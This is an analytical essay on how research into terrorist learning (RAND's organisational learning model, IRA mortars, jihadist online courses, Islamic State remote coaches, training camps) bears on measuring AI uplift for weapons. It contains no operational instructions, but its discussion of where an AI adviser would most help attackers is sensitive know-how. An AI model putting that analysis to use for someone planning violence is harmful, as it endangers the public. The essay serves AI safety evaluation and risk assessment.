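# What research on how militant groups learn implies for estimating AI uplift

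## What AI uplift is and how militant groups learn

AI uplift is the difference between what a person or group can achieve with help from artificial intelligence and what they could achieve with the best other help available. The term is used mainly in AI safety, a field that studies how AI systems might cause harm and how to prevent it. Researchers in the field study whether a chatbot could bring a terrorist closer to a working weapon, and AI companies use their findings to help decide which safeguards a new model needs before release.

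A second body of research, much older than chatbots, examines how terrorist and insurgent groups have acquired their skills. It largely documents their use of manuals, training camps and experienced comrades, and their many failures. It matters for uplift because any estimate of what AI adds depends on what militants could already do without it and what kept them from doing more.

### Measuring uplift

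If p₀ is an actor's chance of success without AI and p₁ is its chance with AI, relative uplift is the ratio p₁/p₀ and absolute uplift is the difference p₁ − p₀. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an attack takes a sound plan and the practical skill to carry it out, and that an AI adviser raises the chance of a sound plan from 20 to 80 per cent. A clumsy group that can carry out one sound plan in twenty goes from a 1 per cent chance of success to 4 per cent. A skilled group that can carry out half of its sound plans goes from 10 per cent to 40. Relative uplift is four in both cases, but absolute uplift, which determines how many more attacks succeed, is 3 percentage points for the clumsy group and 30 for the skilled one. The example overstates AI's help to skilled groups that already have sound plans, as they often will, because AI can then add little.

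Ratios are also unstable when p₀ is tiny. If one unaided participant in a trial of thirty succeeds, a second success by luck halves the ratio, and if none succeeds the ratio is undefined. A single overall figure doesn't show which stages AI helped with. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes biological uplift so far as ambiguous, uneven and stage-specific, and a large gain in planning can come with no gain in lab work.

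*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. Uplift can be zero, and bad advice can make it negative.

Most of the difficulty is in choosing the baseline, p₀. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) bases it on an attacker who makes little or no use of AI. Experiments need a more concrete baseline, often internet access. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), for example, compared people who had only internet access with people who also had ChatGPT. Companies write similar baselines into their safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy, which sets a threshold at "material uplift" beyond other publicly available research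 or tools, and criticizes it for never defining "material". *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, takes the word to mean statistically significant and of meaningful magnitude, but someone must still decide what magnitude is meaningful.

None of these baselines includes a human teacher, which is a serious omission for militants. A chatbot that would greatly help someone who has only a search engine may add nothing for someone who can message an experienced bomb-maker. The uplift from the same model can therefore range from large to none, depending on whether an attacker's best other help is a web search, a manual or a veteran teaching in person.

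The baseline also changes as AI spreads. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that compared novices planning a biological weapon with the help of Beam, a new model, against novices using Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. This comparison is useful for deciding whether to release Beam, because it measures what Beam adds when Kimi K3 is already available. It doesn't show what either model adds to a library. The two groups could perform equally well because both models were useless or because both were excellent. The comparison alone therefore doesn't support the report's conclusion that neither model gave novices material help, even setting aside the small sample and the outlier that the report mentions.

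### Learning as something a group does

The most useful account of what militants do with help once they have it is *Aptitude for Destruction* (2005), by Brian Jackson and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation. It examines how terrorist groups learn and whether police and intelligence services could use that knowledge. Its central idea, organisational learning, comes from research on business firms. A group learns in this sense when it acquires, interprets, distributes and stores knowledge so that the knowledge outlasts individual members. If a bomb-maker learns a technique and is then arrested, the group has learned it only if other members can still do it.

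Acquiring knowledge is the part of learning that most resembles asking a chatbot. A group can watch what others do, cooperate with them, recruit or consult an expert, or obtain weapons and plans. It can also rely on its founders' knowledge, its own experience, and deliberate research and training. Watching from a distance is easy, but an observer sees the effects of an attack and little of the preparation.

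Interpretation means deciding what new knowledge means for the group, including whether its current methods are working, whether a new one would help, and whether an old routine is outdated. This takes background knowledge, time and a willingness to admit failure. Distribution gets the knowledge to the members who can use it. Wider circulation makes it more likely that someone will see its value, but also gives the police more to intercept. Storage keeps the knowledge available. New groups keep nearly all of it in members' heads, where a single arrest can destroy it, while older groups also store it in manuals, routines and specialised units.

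The order of the four parts of learning varies, and a group that fails at one may lose the benefit of the others. The RAND team found that published work contained plenty on how groups gathered knowledge but little on how they judged success or failure. This is a problem for estimating uplift, because an estimate based on the information an AI model can provide covers only acquisition, and the rest is guesswork.

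The team reviewed the literature on learning in organisations and on terrorism, then wrote case studies of five groups from published sources and interviews with academics, intelligence officers and police who had dealt with the groups. The five were Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult; Hizballah, the Lebanese movement; Jemaah Islamiyah, a jihadist group in Southeast Asia; the Provisional Irish Republican Army; and the radical environmental movement, a loose collection of activists who commit sabotage in the name of the Earth Liberation Front and the Animal Liberation Front. In September 2004 about 25 practitioners and academics discussed the preliminary results at a workshop in Washington and Santa Monica. The team left out al-Qaeda because it was changing too fast and there was too much material on it.

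The five groups vary widely in type, but RAND chose all of them for their reputation for innovation. It mentions poor learners only in passing, such as Black Star in Greece, which stuck to two simple kinds of attack, and the Tupac Katari Guerrilla Army in Bolivia, which could not keep going after its leaders were captured. Without failed groups for comparison, the study can describe what good learners did but cannot show that poor learners did anything different. RAND also counted a change as learning only if it benefited the group. A militant or analyst who used these cases to judge how the average group does, or how often groups succeed, would therefore be too optimistic.

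The model is also limited to groups, which matters directly for chatbots. According to a footnote in the RAND study, ideas such as organisational memory do not apply to people who act alone, who must still learn what they need but have nobody to distribute that knowledge to.

### The Provisional IRA's mortars

Early in the Provisional IRA's campaign against British rule in Northern Ireland, which began at the end of 1969, the army and police were fortifying their bases, and the group's usual weapons no longer worked well against them. A mortar, which throws an explosive shell in a high arc, could reach over the walls. The group had poor contacts in the international arms trade and chose to make its own mortars.

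The plans reportedly came from military reference books, according to an account RAND compiled from published histories, a memoir and other sources. Building working mortars was harder. Members made the first ones in local machine shops and safe houses. Shells flew far off course and sometimes exploded in residential areas and schools, killing and maiming civilians. Many of the shells that reached their targets failed to explode, and some blew up in the tube and killed the members firing them.

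The group's engineers continued to watch how each version performed, work out what had gone wrong, try other designs and issue new models. The four processes are easy to tell apart in this case. Learning from books was acquisition. The men who fired the weapons could judge and change their own tactics at once without telling anybody, but they had to report technical faults to the engineering department, which could interpret the reports and alter the next model. Over time certain cells became expert users, and knowledge of how to make and fire mortars spread through the organisation. Some attacks may have doubled as experiments. Toby Harnden, a journalist whom RAND cites, suggests that a strike with a single tube in November 1984 was a rehearsal for the attack on Newry police station the following February, which killed nine officers. Later mortar attacks hit 10 Downing Street and Heathrow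 Airport.

Two arrests show how far the group's knowledge had spread beyond individual experts. Gabriel Cleary, the director of engineering, who was most responsible for the group's homemade weapons, went to prison after a failed attempt to import arms in 1987. The group kept introducing better mortars during his five years there. A parallel effort to build anti-aircraft missiles depended on one American engineer, and the group lost the early results when the authorities arrested him.

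Gary Ackerman, in *The Provisional Irish Republican Army* (2016), traces the mortar programme across almost all of the group's operational life. He attributes its start to tactical need, and its continuation to good organisational practices and access to materials, expertise and places to work. Of these, only expertise could be acquired by asking questions, and only in part. In a separate comparison of several such programmes, Ackerman (2016) concludes that some violent groups manage impressive engineering under pressure from security forces, but that success is not guaranteed.

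A good adviser might have shortened the period of failure by helping the engineers work out why a shell had gone wrong. The engineers would still have needed accurate reports of what had happened and somewhere to test the next shell.

### What can go in a book

The Provisional IRA's books contained explicit knowledge, which people can write down and hand over, as in a manual or a plan. The group lacked tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain from practice or from working beside an expert and find hard to put into words. RAND also treats a finished weapon as explicit knowledge, since it can change hands as easily as a book. Most activities need both kinds. A group normally acquires explicit knowledge first and then has to build up enough tacit knowledge to apply it.

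A group that acquires a finished weapon still faces the second step. In the late 1990s Hizballah's state sponsors, Iran and Syria, gave it sophisticated anti-tank missiles and trained its members to use them. The training followed the habits of large regular armies and exposed small Hizballah teams to quick counterattack, so the group had to work out its own way of using the missiles. How much skill a group needs depends on how ambitious it is. The radical environmentalists avoided this problem because their manuals stick to basic acts such as vandalism and arson, which a newcomer can commit with very little tacit knowledge.

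Michael Kenney, who interviewed militants and counterterrorism officials in Britain and Spain, draws a similar distinction between two Greek terms, techne and mētis, in *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (National Institute of Justice, 2010). Techne is abstract technical knowledge that a teacher or document can set out step by step, and it is the same everywhere. It corresponds closely to explicit knowledge. Mētis is practical know-how gained only by doing. It resembles tacit knowledge, but Kenney stresses that it is also local, so a fighter's competence in a guerrilla war may be of little use in a European city. Formal education is no substitute for mētis. The doctors behind the failed car bombings in London and Glasgow in 2007 lacked the bomb-making skill of the petty criminals who had attacked London's transport system two years earlier.

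Acquiring mētis also carries a risk of detection that reading does not. Neighbours and police can notice a militant practising, and they can also notice the mistakes of one who avoids practice.

### What makes a group a good learner

From earlier research on organisations, the RAND team drew eight characteristics that affect how well a group learns.

| Characteristic | How it affects learning |
|---|---|
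| Structure and command | Loose control leaves cells free to experiment; tight control makes it easier to change strategy |
| Communications | Skill passes best face to face, which secrecy restricts |
| Absorptive capacity | Members take in new knowledge more easily when it resembles what they already know |
| Stability of membership | Long service builds expertise; deaths and arrests remove it |
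| Operational environment | A safe haven gives room to test; frequent operations give practice |
| Connections to knowledge sources | Suppliers, experts and other groups can fill gaps |
| Resources devoted to learning | People and money for research improve the odds |
| Culture | Leaders who tolerate failed experiments encourage more of them |

The list gives things to look for, but the team did not try to measure how much each one matters, and could hardly have done so with five capable groups. Some entries also conflict. A secretive cell structure protects members from arrest but cuts them off from the people who could teach them. The Provisional IRA never fully moved to such a structure, partly because some kinds of knowledge still had to pass between cells.

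Absorptive capacity is a group's ability to understand and use new knowledge, given what its members already know. When the Provisional IRA first tried rocket-propelled grenades, it lacked the experience to use them well, and its early attacks were largely ineffective, but it improved with practice. By the time it set out to build anti-aircraft missiles, it had gained relevant skills from years of machining mortars and grenade launchers, so RAND rated its chances higher than those of a group without such experience. Aum Shinrikyo had little relevant experience when it took up biological weapons, and it failed repeatedly. Analysts may reason in a circle by inferring a group's capacity from the successes it is supposed to explain. They can avoid this by judging capacity beforehand, from the members' training and the group's earlier projects.

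A manual assumes some prior knowledge, and readers who lack it get stuck. An AI adviser can explain the same page in simpler terms and answer follow-up questions, so it might lower the absorptive capacity that a group needs, at least for the explicit part of a task. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) similarly argues that in biology, experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to cross gaps between disciplines, while a lack of tacit knowledge and experimental skill remains a significant barrier for non-experts. People with some relevant ability would then gain more than people with none, although they would also have needed the help less.

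Of the eight characteristics, an AI adviser directly improves a group's connections to knowledge, and perhaps its absorptive capacity. It does not provide a safe haven or keep experienced members out of prison. The Provisional IRA had its plans early but still went through a long run of misfires before making them work, so better plans alone would probably have changed little for it. Other militants may have the time, the nerve and somewhere to work, but nobody to ask. AI offers explicit knowledge and advice at almost no cost, so estimating uplift means asking which groups have been failing because they lacked those.

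## Learning at a distance: manuals, online courses and remote coaches

Militants had plenty of written instruction long before chatbots appeared. After the war against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, Arab veterans wrote down what they had learned to preserve it for later recruits. Sympathisers eventually retyped the pages, added to them and put them online. Anne Stenersen, a researcher at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, surveyed this online material in *The Internet: A Virtual Training Camp?* (2008). The largest collection at the time held about 300 Arabic documents, some 10,000 pages in all, and its visitor counter had passed 390,000 by April 2007. Almost all of the material came from open sources, including American army field manuals.

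Stenersen found very little teaching to accompany the online manuals. Al-Qaeda's leaders made no organised effort to train people online, and most of the manuals came from sympathisers who saw posting them as their contribution to the cause. There were so many that beginners struggled to tell good material from bad. One forum member, who reported studying on the internet for two years, wrote a guide to nuclear weapons that was nearly 800 pages long. Other members often let technical mistakes pass because they knew no more about the subject than the writer did. The "experts" who answered questions seemed to have little practical experience, and they could gain a reputation easily because most exchanges covered only the basics. Some readers were suspicious, and one asked whether a series of lessons contained errors planted to injure whoever followed them.

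Al-Qaeda's branch on the Arabian Peninsula did try to teach at a distance. Saudi security services had made ordinary training difficult, so in 2004 the branch published 22 issues of a fortnightly magazine that took readers from physical fitness to weapons and tactics. It printed some of their letters and urged them to form their own small cells. No other influential group copied the idea, and Stenersen did not examine whether the magazine produced any attackers.

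Most militants used the internet, which Stenersen called a "pre-school of jihad", before or alongside training in person. Her colleague Petter Nesser studied how European jihadists had trained since the late 1990s and identified only one cell that might have developed its skills entirely online. Even Abu Mus'ab al-Suri, a jihadist strategist who wanted to move training into every Muslim home, wrote that nobody should make explosives without the supervision of an experienced chemist.

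### A course that lost its teachers

By 2011 militants had more reason to learn at home. American drones were killing al-Qaeda's organisers and bomb-makers in Pakistan and Yemen, and that June Ayman al-Zawahiri, soon to be the group's leader, told supporters in the West to attack where they lived. Stenersen's later paper, *'Bomb-Making for Beginners'* (2013), follows a single online course from start to finish.

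The course began on 20 April 2011 on Shumukh al-Islam, a jihadist forum, when somebody calling himself Adnan Shukri opened a thread for beginners who wanted to learn about explosives. He said he was passing on lessons from a better-known instructor whose manuals were already circulating widely. Shukri posted illustrated booklets and video clips, set homework, answered questions in public and in private messages, and gave an exam at the end of the first part.

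By November the thread had 19,198 views, the most of any on the forum's training pages. A view only means that somebody opened the page, so there were probably far fewer readers, and fewer students still. By the time the teaching stopped, the thread had 324 replies, including Shukri's own posts. Fifty-eight members posted, nine of them more than ten times, and six members handed in answers to the exam.

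The course lasted a month. On 5 May Shukri announced that the senior instructor had lost his internet connection. Shukri carried on alone from the next day, posted the first two lessons of the second part, and disappeared from the forum after 21 May. Nobody took over, although members kept opening the thread for months.

Stenersen could not see the private messages and did not know who the participants were, so the study cannot show whether the six who sat the exam could have built anything. It does show that the course was fragile, and Stenersen names dependence on one or very few instructors as the main weakness of such courses. She thinks this can be fixed. Research on ordinary education suggests that good remote teaching can match a classroom, and she argues that lone attackers would become more dangerous if jihadist groups taught online as systematically as commercial course providers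 do.

Kenney (2010), in *Beyond the Internet*, explains the same poor results differently. He argues that the internet spreads technical steps but is a poor way to pass on experience, and that al-Qaeda probably neglected online training because it had little to gain from it. An AI model could fill much of the gap if online learners were held back by the lack of a patient, reliable teacher, but it would help much less if they were held back by the lack of practice.

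### Judging what they had read

Some learners failed before either explanation could apply, because they could not tell what their material was useful for. In 2004 and 2005 a three-man cell in Ohio, led by Mohammad Zaki Amawi, prepared to fight American forces in Iraq. The men collected propaganda films, downloaded instruction videos and visited a forum that offered basic and advanced training. They also asked for help from Darren Griffin, a former special forces soldier who was secretly working for the FBI. Their only proper weapons training was at a commercial shooting range that Griffin rented for them. A court convicted all three in 2008.

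Stenersen takes their search for a trainer as a sign that they couldn't absorb the material alone. That is fairly weak evidence, since people with good manuals may still want a teacher. Stronger evidence is that one member, Marwan El Hindi, wanted to train new recruits with a video that was probably too advanced for anyone without experience of explosives. The video was also no use for recruitment, because it contained only dry instruction.

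In 2001 José Padilla, an American member of al-Qaeda, proposed building a nuclear bomb from instructions he had found on the internet. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the main planner of the September 11 attacks, told him to carry out a conventional attack instead, and Mohammed Atef, a senior commander, designed one for him. Padilla's bad idea did al-Qaeda little harm because he had superiors who could recognise it, whereas a person working alone has nobody to do that.

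Dhiren Barot, an al-Qaeda member in Britain, did far better with the same kind of public information. He spent months working through scientific articles, library books and websites, and relied on them more than on jihadist manuals. Stenersen considers the plan he produced viable. British police arrested him in 2004 before he could try it, so his case is evidence of skill in research but not of the ability to carry out the plan.

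### Two bombers who taught themselves

Two far-right attackers carried out bombings after mainly teaching themselves. In 1995 Timothy McVeigh destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City with a truck bomb, killing 168 people. He reportedly took ideas from far-right literature and tested them on an abandoned farm. In July 2011 Anders Behring Breivik killed eight people with a bomb in Oslo's government quarter, then shot dead 69 more at a Labour Party youth camp on the island of Utøya.

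Breivik kept a detailed diary, which makes his preparation unusually easy to follow. He claimed to have spent 200 hours over two weeks, more than 14 hours a day, finding and studying instructions on the internet. Making the explosives then took him two months. On those figures, an adviser that had done all of his reading for him would have saved about two weeks out of eleven. Good advice might also have saved him time in the second stage, but he would still have had to do the work. He was writing for admirers, so he may have exaggerated how hard he worked.

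Both men had time, patience and somewhere private to work. Breivik had rented a farm, where he could spend weeks on a task that neighbours in a block of flats would probably have noticed. McVeigh was an army veteran and had an accomplice. Neither man had a teacher. Stenersen concludes that a dedicated person who can absorb and analyse information alone doesn't need jihadist forums or al-Qaeda's manuals. She thinks the forums matter more to less dedicated people, who lack the patience for long research and don't know where to begin.

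McVeigh and Breivik are famous because their bombs worked, while some of those who tried the same thing and gave up after a week will have left no trace. The two cases therefore show that a person can succeed this way, but they are almost no help in estimating how rare such people are.

### Knowing the place

McVeigh and Breivik also attacked countries they had lived in all their lives. Kenney stresses the importance of this kind of familiarity in his National Institute of Justice article. Over five months he interviewed militants, including former Guantánamo detainees and members of the British Islamist group al-Muhajiroun, and he also used court documents and news reports.

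His clearest example is the September 11 plot. Al-Qaeda first chose Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar as pilots. Both had trained in Afghanistan and fought in Bosnia, and they were experienced by the standards of a guerrilla army. But in southern California they struggled to rent an apartment, needed help from English-speaking residents, and failed to learn English or finish flight school. Al-Qaeda replaced them as pilots with Mohammed Atta, Marwan al-Shehhi and Ziad Jarrah, who had lived in Germany for years, spoke English and already knew how to get by in the West.

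The men who bombed commuter trains in Madrid in 2004, killing 191 people, also knew their surroundings well. Several came from North Africa but had settled in Madrid and spoke fluent Spanish. Some had criminal experience, including Jamal Ahmidan, a veteran drug smuggler. The cell got its explosives through a chain of personal acquaintances, in which another dealer introduced Ahmidan to José Emilio Suárez Trashorras, a former miner who could get hold of them. Investigators found a downloaded jihadist training course on one of the cell's computers, but Stenersen doubts that it significantly influenced the attack.

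Kenney compares the failed car bombings of 2007 with the London bombings of 2005, which killed 56 people including the four bombers. The comparison is hard to interpret because the attackers differed in more than education, as two of the 2005 bombers had also trained in Pakistan. Kenney treats that training as an addition to the local knowledge they had from growing up in Britain, which helped them travel and buy what they needed without attracting police attention. But the same two cases also fit the view that the training mattered more.

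The longer account of this fieldwork, *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy, Final Report* (2008), finds that militants learned mostly through hands-on training from other militants, and that the internet played a small role. Secrecy kept many novices from meeting experienced people. In some conspiracies the same few people watched the target, built the bomb and carried out the attack, so nobody could specialise. Even the Madrid bombers were careless, and investigators identified them so quickly that they had little chance to pass on what they had learned.

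### How much the internet helped

Kenney did his fieldwork before smartphones and encrypted messaging were common, and he mostly studied people who could find other militants to teach them. Paul Gill and colleagues later compiled figures on convicted terrorists in Britain, which show a larger role for the internet. *Same Kind of Different* (Taylor, Holbrook and Joinson, 2017), a reply to Gill's work, reports that 54 per cent of the offenders had learned about some aspect of the activity online, 32 per cent had prepared for an attack online, and 10 per cent had overcome a hurdle in their plan with the help of the internet.

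Extreme-right offenders were significantly more likely than jihadists to learn online. Gill and colleagues suggest this is because the far right had fewer physical places to gain practical skills. People who planned bombings and other complicated attacks also tended to look for instructions online, presumably because they had nobody nearby to ask. McVeigh and Breivik similarly relied on their own research. People seem to use remote sources to learn what others learn in person.

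Taylor and colleagues raise several doubts about what the numbers measure. A few crude searches may count as learning even if they left the searcher more confused. An offender may look something up online to check what a comrade has already explained. If one member of a four-person cell downloads a manual and gives copies to the others, the records may show only one online learner. This problem also weakens the finding that people who act alone do more of their learning online, since some members of cells got the same material second-hand.

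Online activity may even keep some people from acting. Taylor and colleagues cite Gilbert Ramsay, a scholar of online jihadism, who observed that people can enjoy militant internet culture for its own sake, which can give them reasons not to go further. This could help explain why a course with 19,000 views produced only six exam papers, though laziness could also explain it.

For estimating uplift, the 10 per cent who overcame a hurdle are more informative than the 54 per cent who learned something, because a person can learn a lot online without getting any closer to an attack. Neither figure shows what the offenders would have managed without the internet. The data cover only convicted offenders, so they leave out attackers who died and plotters who were never caught.

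### Coaches who answered messages

Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized much of Syria and Iraq in 2014, gave some followers personal replies from experienced members, which the forum courses lacked. These remote coaches guided attackers by message from abroad and are the closest human precedent for an AI adviser. HSToday, a homeland security news site, uses "virtually planned" only for plots in which the attackers had sustained online contact with Islamic State operatives but no physical connection to the group, such as having trained or fought with it. It credits Thomas Hegghammer and Petter Nesser with first treating this as a distinct type of plot, in 2015.

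Militants coached attackers remotely before the term "virtual planner" came into use. Anwar al-Awlaki, a Yemeni-American preacher, corresponded with Western sympathisers by email and helped at least one of them plan an attack. Encrypted messaging made such contact easier. *"Virtual Planners" in the Arsenal of Islamic State External Operations* (2018) argues that Islamic State's leaders turned to remote coaching because military pressure, police work and tighter control of the Turkish border had made it harder to send trained fighters home. The coaches gathered local recruits, gave them technical advice and picked targets.

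The best account of the American cases is *The Threat to the United States from the Islamic State's Virtual Entrepreneurs* (Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens, 2017), which draws on court filings and interviews with officials, reporters and lawyers. At least eight (21 per cent) of the 38 plots and attacks that Islamic State inspired in the United States between March 2014 and March 2017 involved a coach. Much of the coaching came from about a dozen English-speaking members in Raqqa, Syria, whom the FBI called "the Legion". The most prominent was Junaid Hussain, a former hacker from Britain. Little of the help was technical, as the cases below show.

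| Attacker | What the coach supplied | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Munir Abdulkader, Ohio, 2015 | An overall plan, the name and address of a soldier to kill, encouragement | An FBI informant was in on the plot; police arrested him |
| Usaamah Rahim, Massachusetts, 2015 | Instructions about a target, advice on knives | Officers shot him dead when he came at them with a knife |
| Elton Simpson, Texas, 2015 | Encouragement and a religious interpretation of his dreams | Police killed him and his accomplice; one guard suffered a wound |
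| Fareed Mumuni, New York, 2015 | Religious permission to die in an attack, through a friend | He stabbed an FBI agent, whose body armour stopped the knife |
| Emanuel Lutchman, New York, 2015 | A date, advice, and a promise to vouch for him to Islamic State | His three accomplices all worked for the FBI |
| Mohamed Jalloh, Virginia, 2016 | $700 and an introduction to an accomplice | The accomplice was an FBI informant |

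Some of this help came from the coach's standing, not their knowledge. Simpson asked about his dreams because he believed he was in touch with somebody close to a genuine jihadist scholar. Lutchman wanted a place in Islamic State, and only a member could promise him one. Michael Steinbach, then a senior FBI official, said the coaches often left the details to the attacker after "showing them a menu of targets". The coaches also regularly asked for a video or a written pledge, which didn't help an attack succeed but let Islamic State claim it afterwards.

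### How the coached plots fared

Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens call coaching a game changer, yet in their own cases, no coached attack in the United States killed anyone except the attackers. In at least five of the eight plots, the would-be attacker was also in contact with an FBI informant or undercover agent. Contact with the coach could itself attract attention, and Rahim came under surveillance partly because of his messages to Hussain. Jalloh would have been better off without a coach, because his coach introduced him to the FBI's informant. In cases like these, the uplift from coaching was probably negative.

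Coaching was more common in Europe. Nesser, Stenersen and Oftedal (2016), in *Jihadi Terrorism in Europe*, found online instruction from Islamic State's networks in 19 of 38 plots between 2014 and October 2016. They linked another 12 plots with high confidence to the group's foreign operations section and its allies, and nearly all of those involved people who had fought or trained abroad and come home. Cells that Islamic State had trained and sent carried out the attacks in Paris in November 2015 and Brussels in March 2016. Those two attacks and a truck attack in Nice, for which no coach had come to light by late 2017, caused most of the deaths from jihadi attacks in Europe in those years.

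The clearest case of coached attackers killing someone came in July 2016, when two teenagers with knives murdered an 85-year-old priest in northern France. Rachid Kassim, an Islamic State member who ran a channel on the messaging service Telegram, had been in touch with them. According to Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens, officials also suspected Kassim of orchestrating more than half of the 17 plots that French authorities foiled in 2016. He may well have persuaded people to act who otherwise would not have. But a knife attack on an elderly man takes no skill that needs teaching, so the case is better evidence that a coach can motivate attackers than that a coach can instruct them.

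Observers disagree about which attacks count as remotely coached. Investigators established that Anis Amri, who drove a truck into a Berlin Christmas market in December 2016, had communicated with Islamic State operatives over Telegram at least once. Daveed Gartenstein-Ross and Madeleine Blackman wrote in War on the Rocks, a website on security affairs, that the attack had many hallmarks of remote planning, though they acknowledged that much about it remained unknown. But Amri also had jihadist mentors and friends in Germany, and no public evidence showed that a coach had planned the attack. Counts of coached plots depend heavily on whether cases like his are included.

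Few coached attackers tried anything technically difficult, and the known attempts had mixed results. In India, Islamic State coaches worked with a small group of sympathisers for 17 months but got them only two rusty pistols and unusable ammunition. The coaches also sent a link to a video on making explosives. The recruits followed it and failed, as people with only a manual tend to, even though they had live coaches. Police, who had been listening to their phones, then arrested them.

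In Australia a coach got much further in 2017 because the plotters received materials as well as advice. The plot involved four Lebanese-Australian brothers. One, who had become an Islamic State commander in Syria, put his brothers in Sydney in touch with a coach, and the group shipped them explosives and bomb parts from Turkey with assembly instructions. Australian police said the result was a fully functioning bomb. The plotters took it to the airport in a passenger's luggage but abandoned the attempt, for reasons that Australian and Lebanese officials described differently. Police said that airport screening would have caught it. The brothers then turned to a device for releasing poison gas and were a long way from finishing it when police arrested them. They got further with the bomb, for which the Islamic State had supplied the difficult parts, and they had that supplier through a brother.

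*"Virtual Planners"* concludes that coached attacks in Europe and the United States had been less successful than attacks by foreign fighters, though it warns that attacks in Southeast Asia may be a sign of worse to come. The comparison is an unfair measure of coaching. Many people turned to a coach because they could not travel. Abdulkader and Lutchman, for example, had both wanted to join Islamic State abroad before their coaches redirected them to attacks at home. They might have failed with any amount of help. Estimating uplift would require comparing a coached attacker with a similar person who had only the internet. Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens make no such comparison, and they concede that the coaches' effect is difficult to measure.

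Like the forum course, coaching had the weakness of relying on a few people. Airstrikes killed Hussain, two other members of the Legion and another leading coach in 2015 and 2016, and a fifth surrendered in Somalia. American cases with a coach fell from six in 2015 to one in 2016, although some later cases may not yet have reached the courts when Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens did their count. They doubted that others could easily take over the coaching if Islamic State lost its territory, because coaches outside that territory would be easier to intercept and would have less authority with recruits.

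An AI adviser, if its safeguards did not stop it, could supply most of what the forum teachers and manuals offered, and more dependably. It can tell a beginner where to start, sort good material from bad, and answer questions at any hour, and it would not disappear after a month. It could have told El Hindi that his video was too advanced for recruits, or told Padilla to give up his idea of a nuclear bomb. It would have helped Breivik less with his two months of work than with his two weeks of reading, because it cannot give a learner practice or a private place to practise. It also could not supply the money, bomb parts, introductions or place in the organisation that remote coaches provided. It may be able to encourage an attacker, but it lacks the standing in a militant group to bless an attack. The failures of the coached plots give some reason to doubt that good advice alone turns novices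 into competent bombers, but only a weak one, because most coaches never tried to teach a difficult skill.

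## Training camps and returning fighters

Islamic State's remote coaches could answer a recruit's questions, but an instructor in a training camp could also watch the recruit work. Before 2001, al-Qaeda's camps in Afghanistan were fairly easy to reach, and Stenersen describes this training as central to the leaders' plans. Some people who passed through such camps later took part in the worst attacks in the West, but it is unclear how much of this was due to skills they learned there. Camps also gave recruits several things that have little to do with skill, and studies of returnees, the people who trained or fought abroad and came home, disagree about whether the experience made their plots more successful.

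### What recruits got besides lessons

Al-Qaeda recognised that it could not teach everything at a distance. Around 1999 and 2000 it ran a programme for future leaders in Afghanistan. According to Fadil Harun, a senior member whom Stenersen cites, students learned some of the theory by letter and practical skills in the camps and at the Taliban's front lines. In a camp, a beginner could try a task beside someone experienced who could correct mistakes on the spot.

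Thomas Hegghammer's *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (2013) cites memoirs by former foreign fighters which suggest that most volunteers received basic paramilitary training and only a handful learned bomb-making or other skills for operating in a Western city.

*Doctrines for Jihadi Terrorist Training* (Lia, 2008) compares four influential jihadist theorists. They disagreed about where to train and for what purpose, but all four put ideological and spiritual preparation ahead of weapons. Abdallah Azzam, who led the Arab volunteers in Afghanistan in the 1980s, treated the journey as a test of commitment. A man who had left his family and job had shown that he was serious, and he had fewer people around him to change his mind. Azzam thought that volunteers who stayed two days in camp and then hurried to the front lacked determination. He also worried about homesickness, so he placed newcomers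 with others of similar language and background until new friends replaced their old ones.

Sayyid Imam al-Sharif, the ideologue of the Egyptian Islamic Jihad group, valued camps partly because they showed a man's "true nature and behaviour", which a secret organisation badly needs to know. Islamic State's coaches could not vet the people around their American recruits this way, and many of those people turned out to be working for the FBI.

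These writings describe what camps were meant to do. Abu Mus'ab al-Suri, who had taught in them, complained that many volunteers, especially those from the Gulf, arrived with "empty heads" and left the same way. But some recruits came out with a new purpose. Hegghammer found 107 people who had been abroad before joining a plot in the West. Only two had said they left to train for such an attack, while at least 45 had said they wanted to join a foreign insurgency. Many records don't include a motive, so two is probably too low, but the gap is wide.

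Hegghammer uses the term "enlistment" for one way that people who go abroad to fight end up attacking at home. A volunteer arrives at a camp whose leaders want to strike the West, makes friends, grows loyal to his commanders, and finds it hard to refuse when they ask him to go home and attack. Members of the Hamburg cell, which took part in the September 11 attacks, had gone to Afghanistan to train for the war in Chechnya. Najibullah Zazi, who plotted to bomb the New York subway in 2009, had set out to join the Taliban before al-Qaeda recruited him in Peshawar. These men got the idea of the attack, as well as the training for it, from the camp.

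Other fighters came home without orders, but combat had weakened their scruples about attacking civilians. Taimour Abdelwahhab trained in Iraq and then attempted a suicide bombing in Stockholm in 2010, apparently on his own initiative. His training was not enough to keep him from botching the attack.

Travel also put people in touch with groups they had not been looking for. Fritz Gelowicz and another member of a German cell arrested in 2007 told a court that they had hoped to fight in Iraq. They ended up with the support of the Islamic Jihad Union, an offshoot of an Uzbek militant group. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Lessons Learned from the September 2007 German Terrorist Plot*, the union offered recruits, mostly Europeans and North Africans, training in Waziristan, Pakistan.

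### Instructors who trained instructors

When Adnan Shukri vanished from the Shumukh forum, nobody took over his explosives course. The camps were better at replacing teachers. Al-Qaeda's chief bomb-maker in the 1990s was an Egyptian known as Abu Abdul Rahman al-Muhajir, who built the bombs for the 1998 attacks on two American embassies in East Africa and later taught in Afghanistan. After al-Qaeda hired Tarek Mahmoud el-Sawah to teach bomb-making, he took specialised training from al-Muhajir and then an advanced course from another instructor, Abu Tariq al-Tunisi. He taught explosives from June 2001, and he wrote a manual of about 400 pages.

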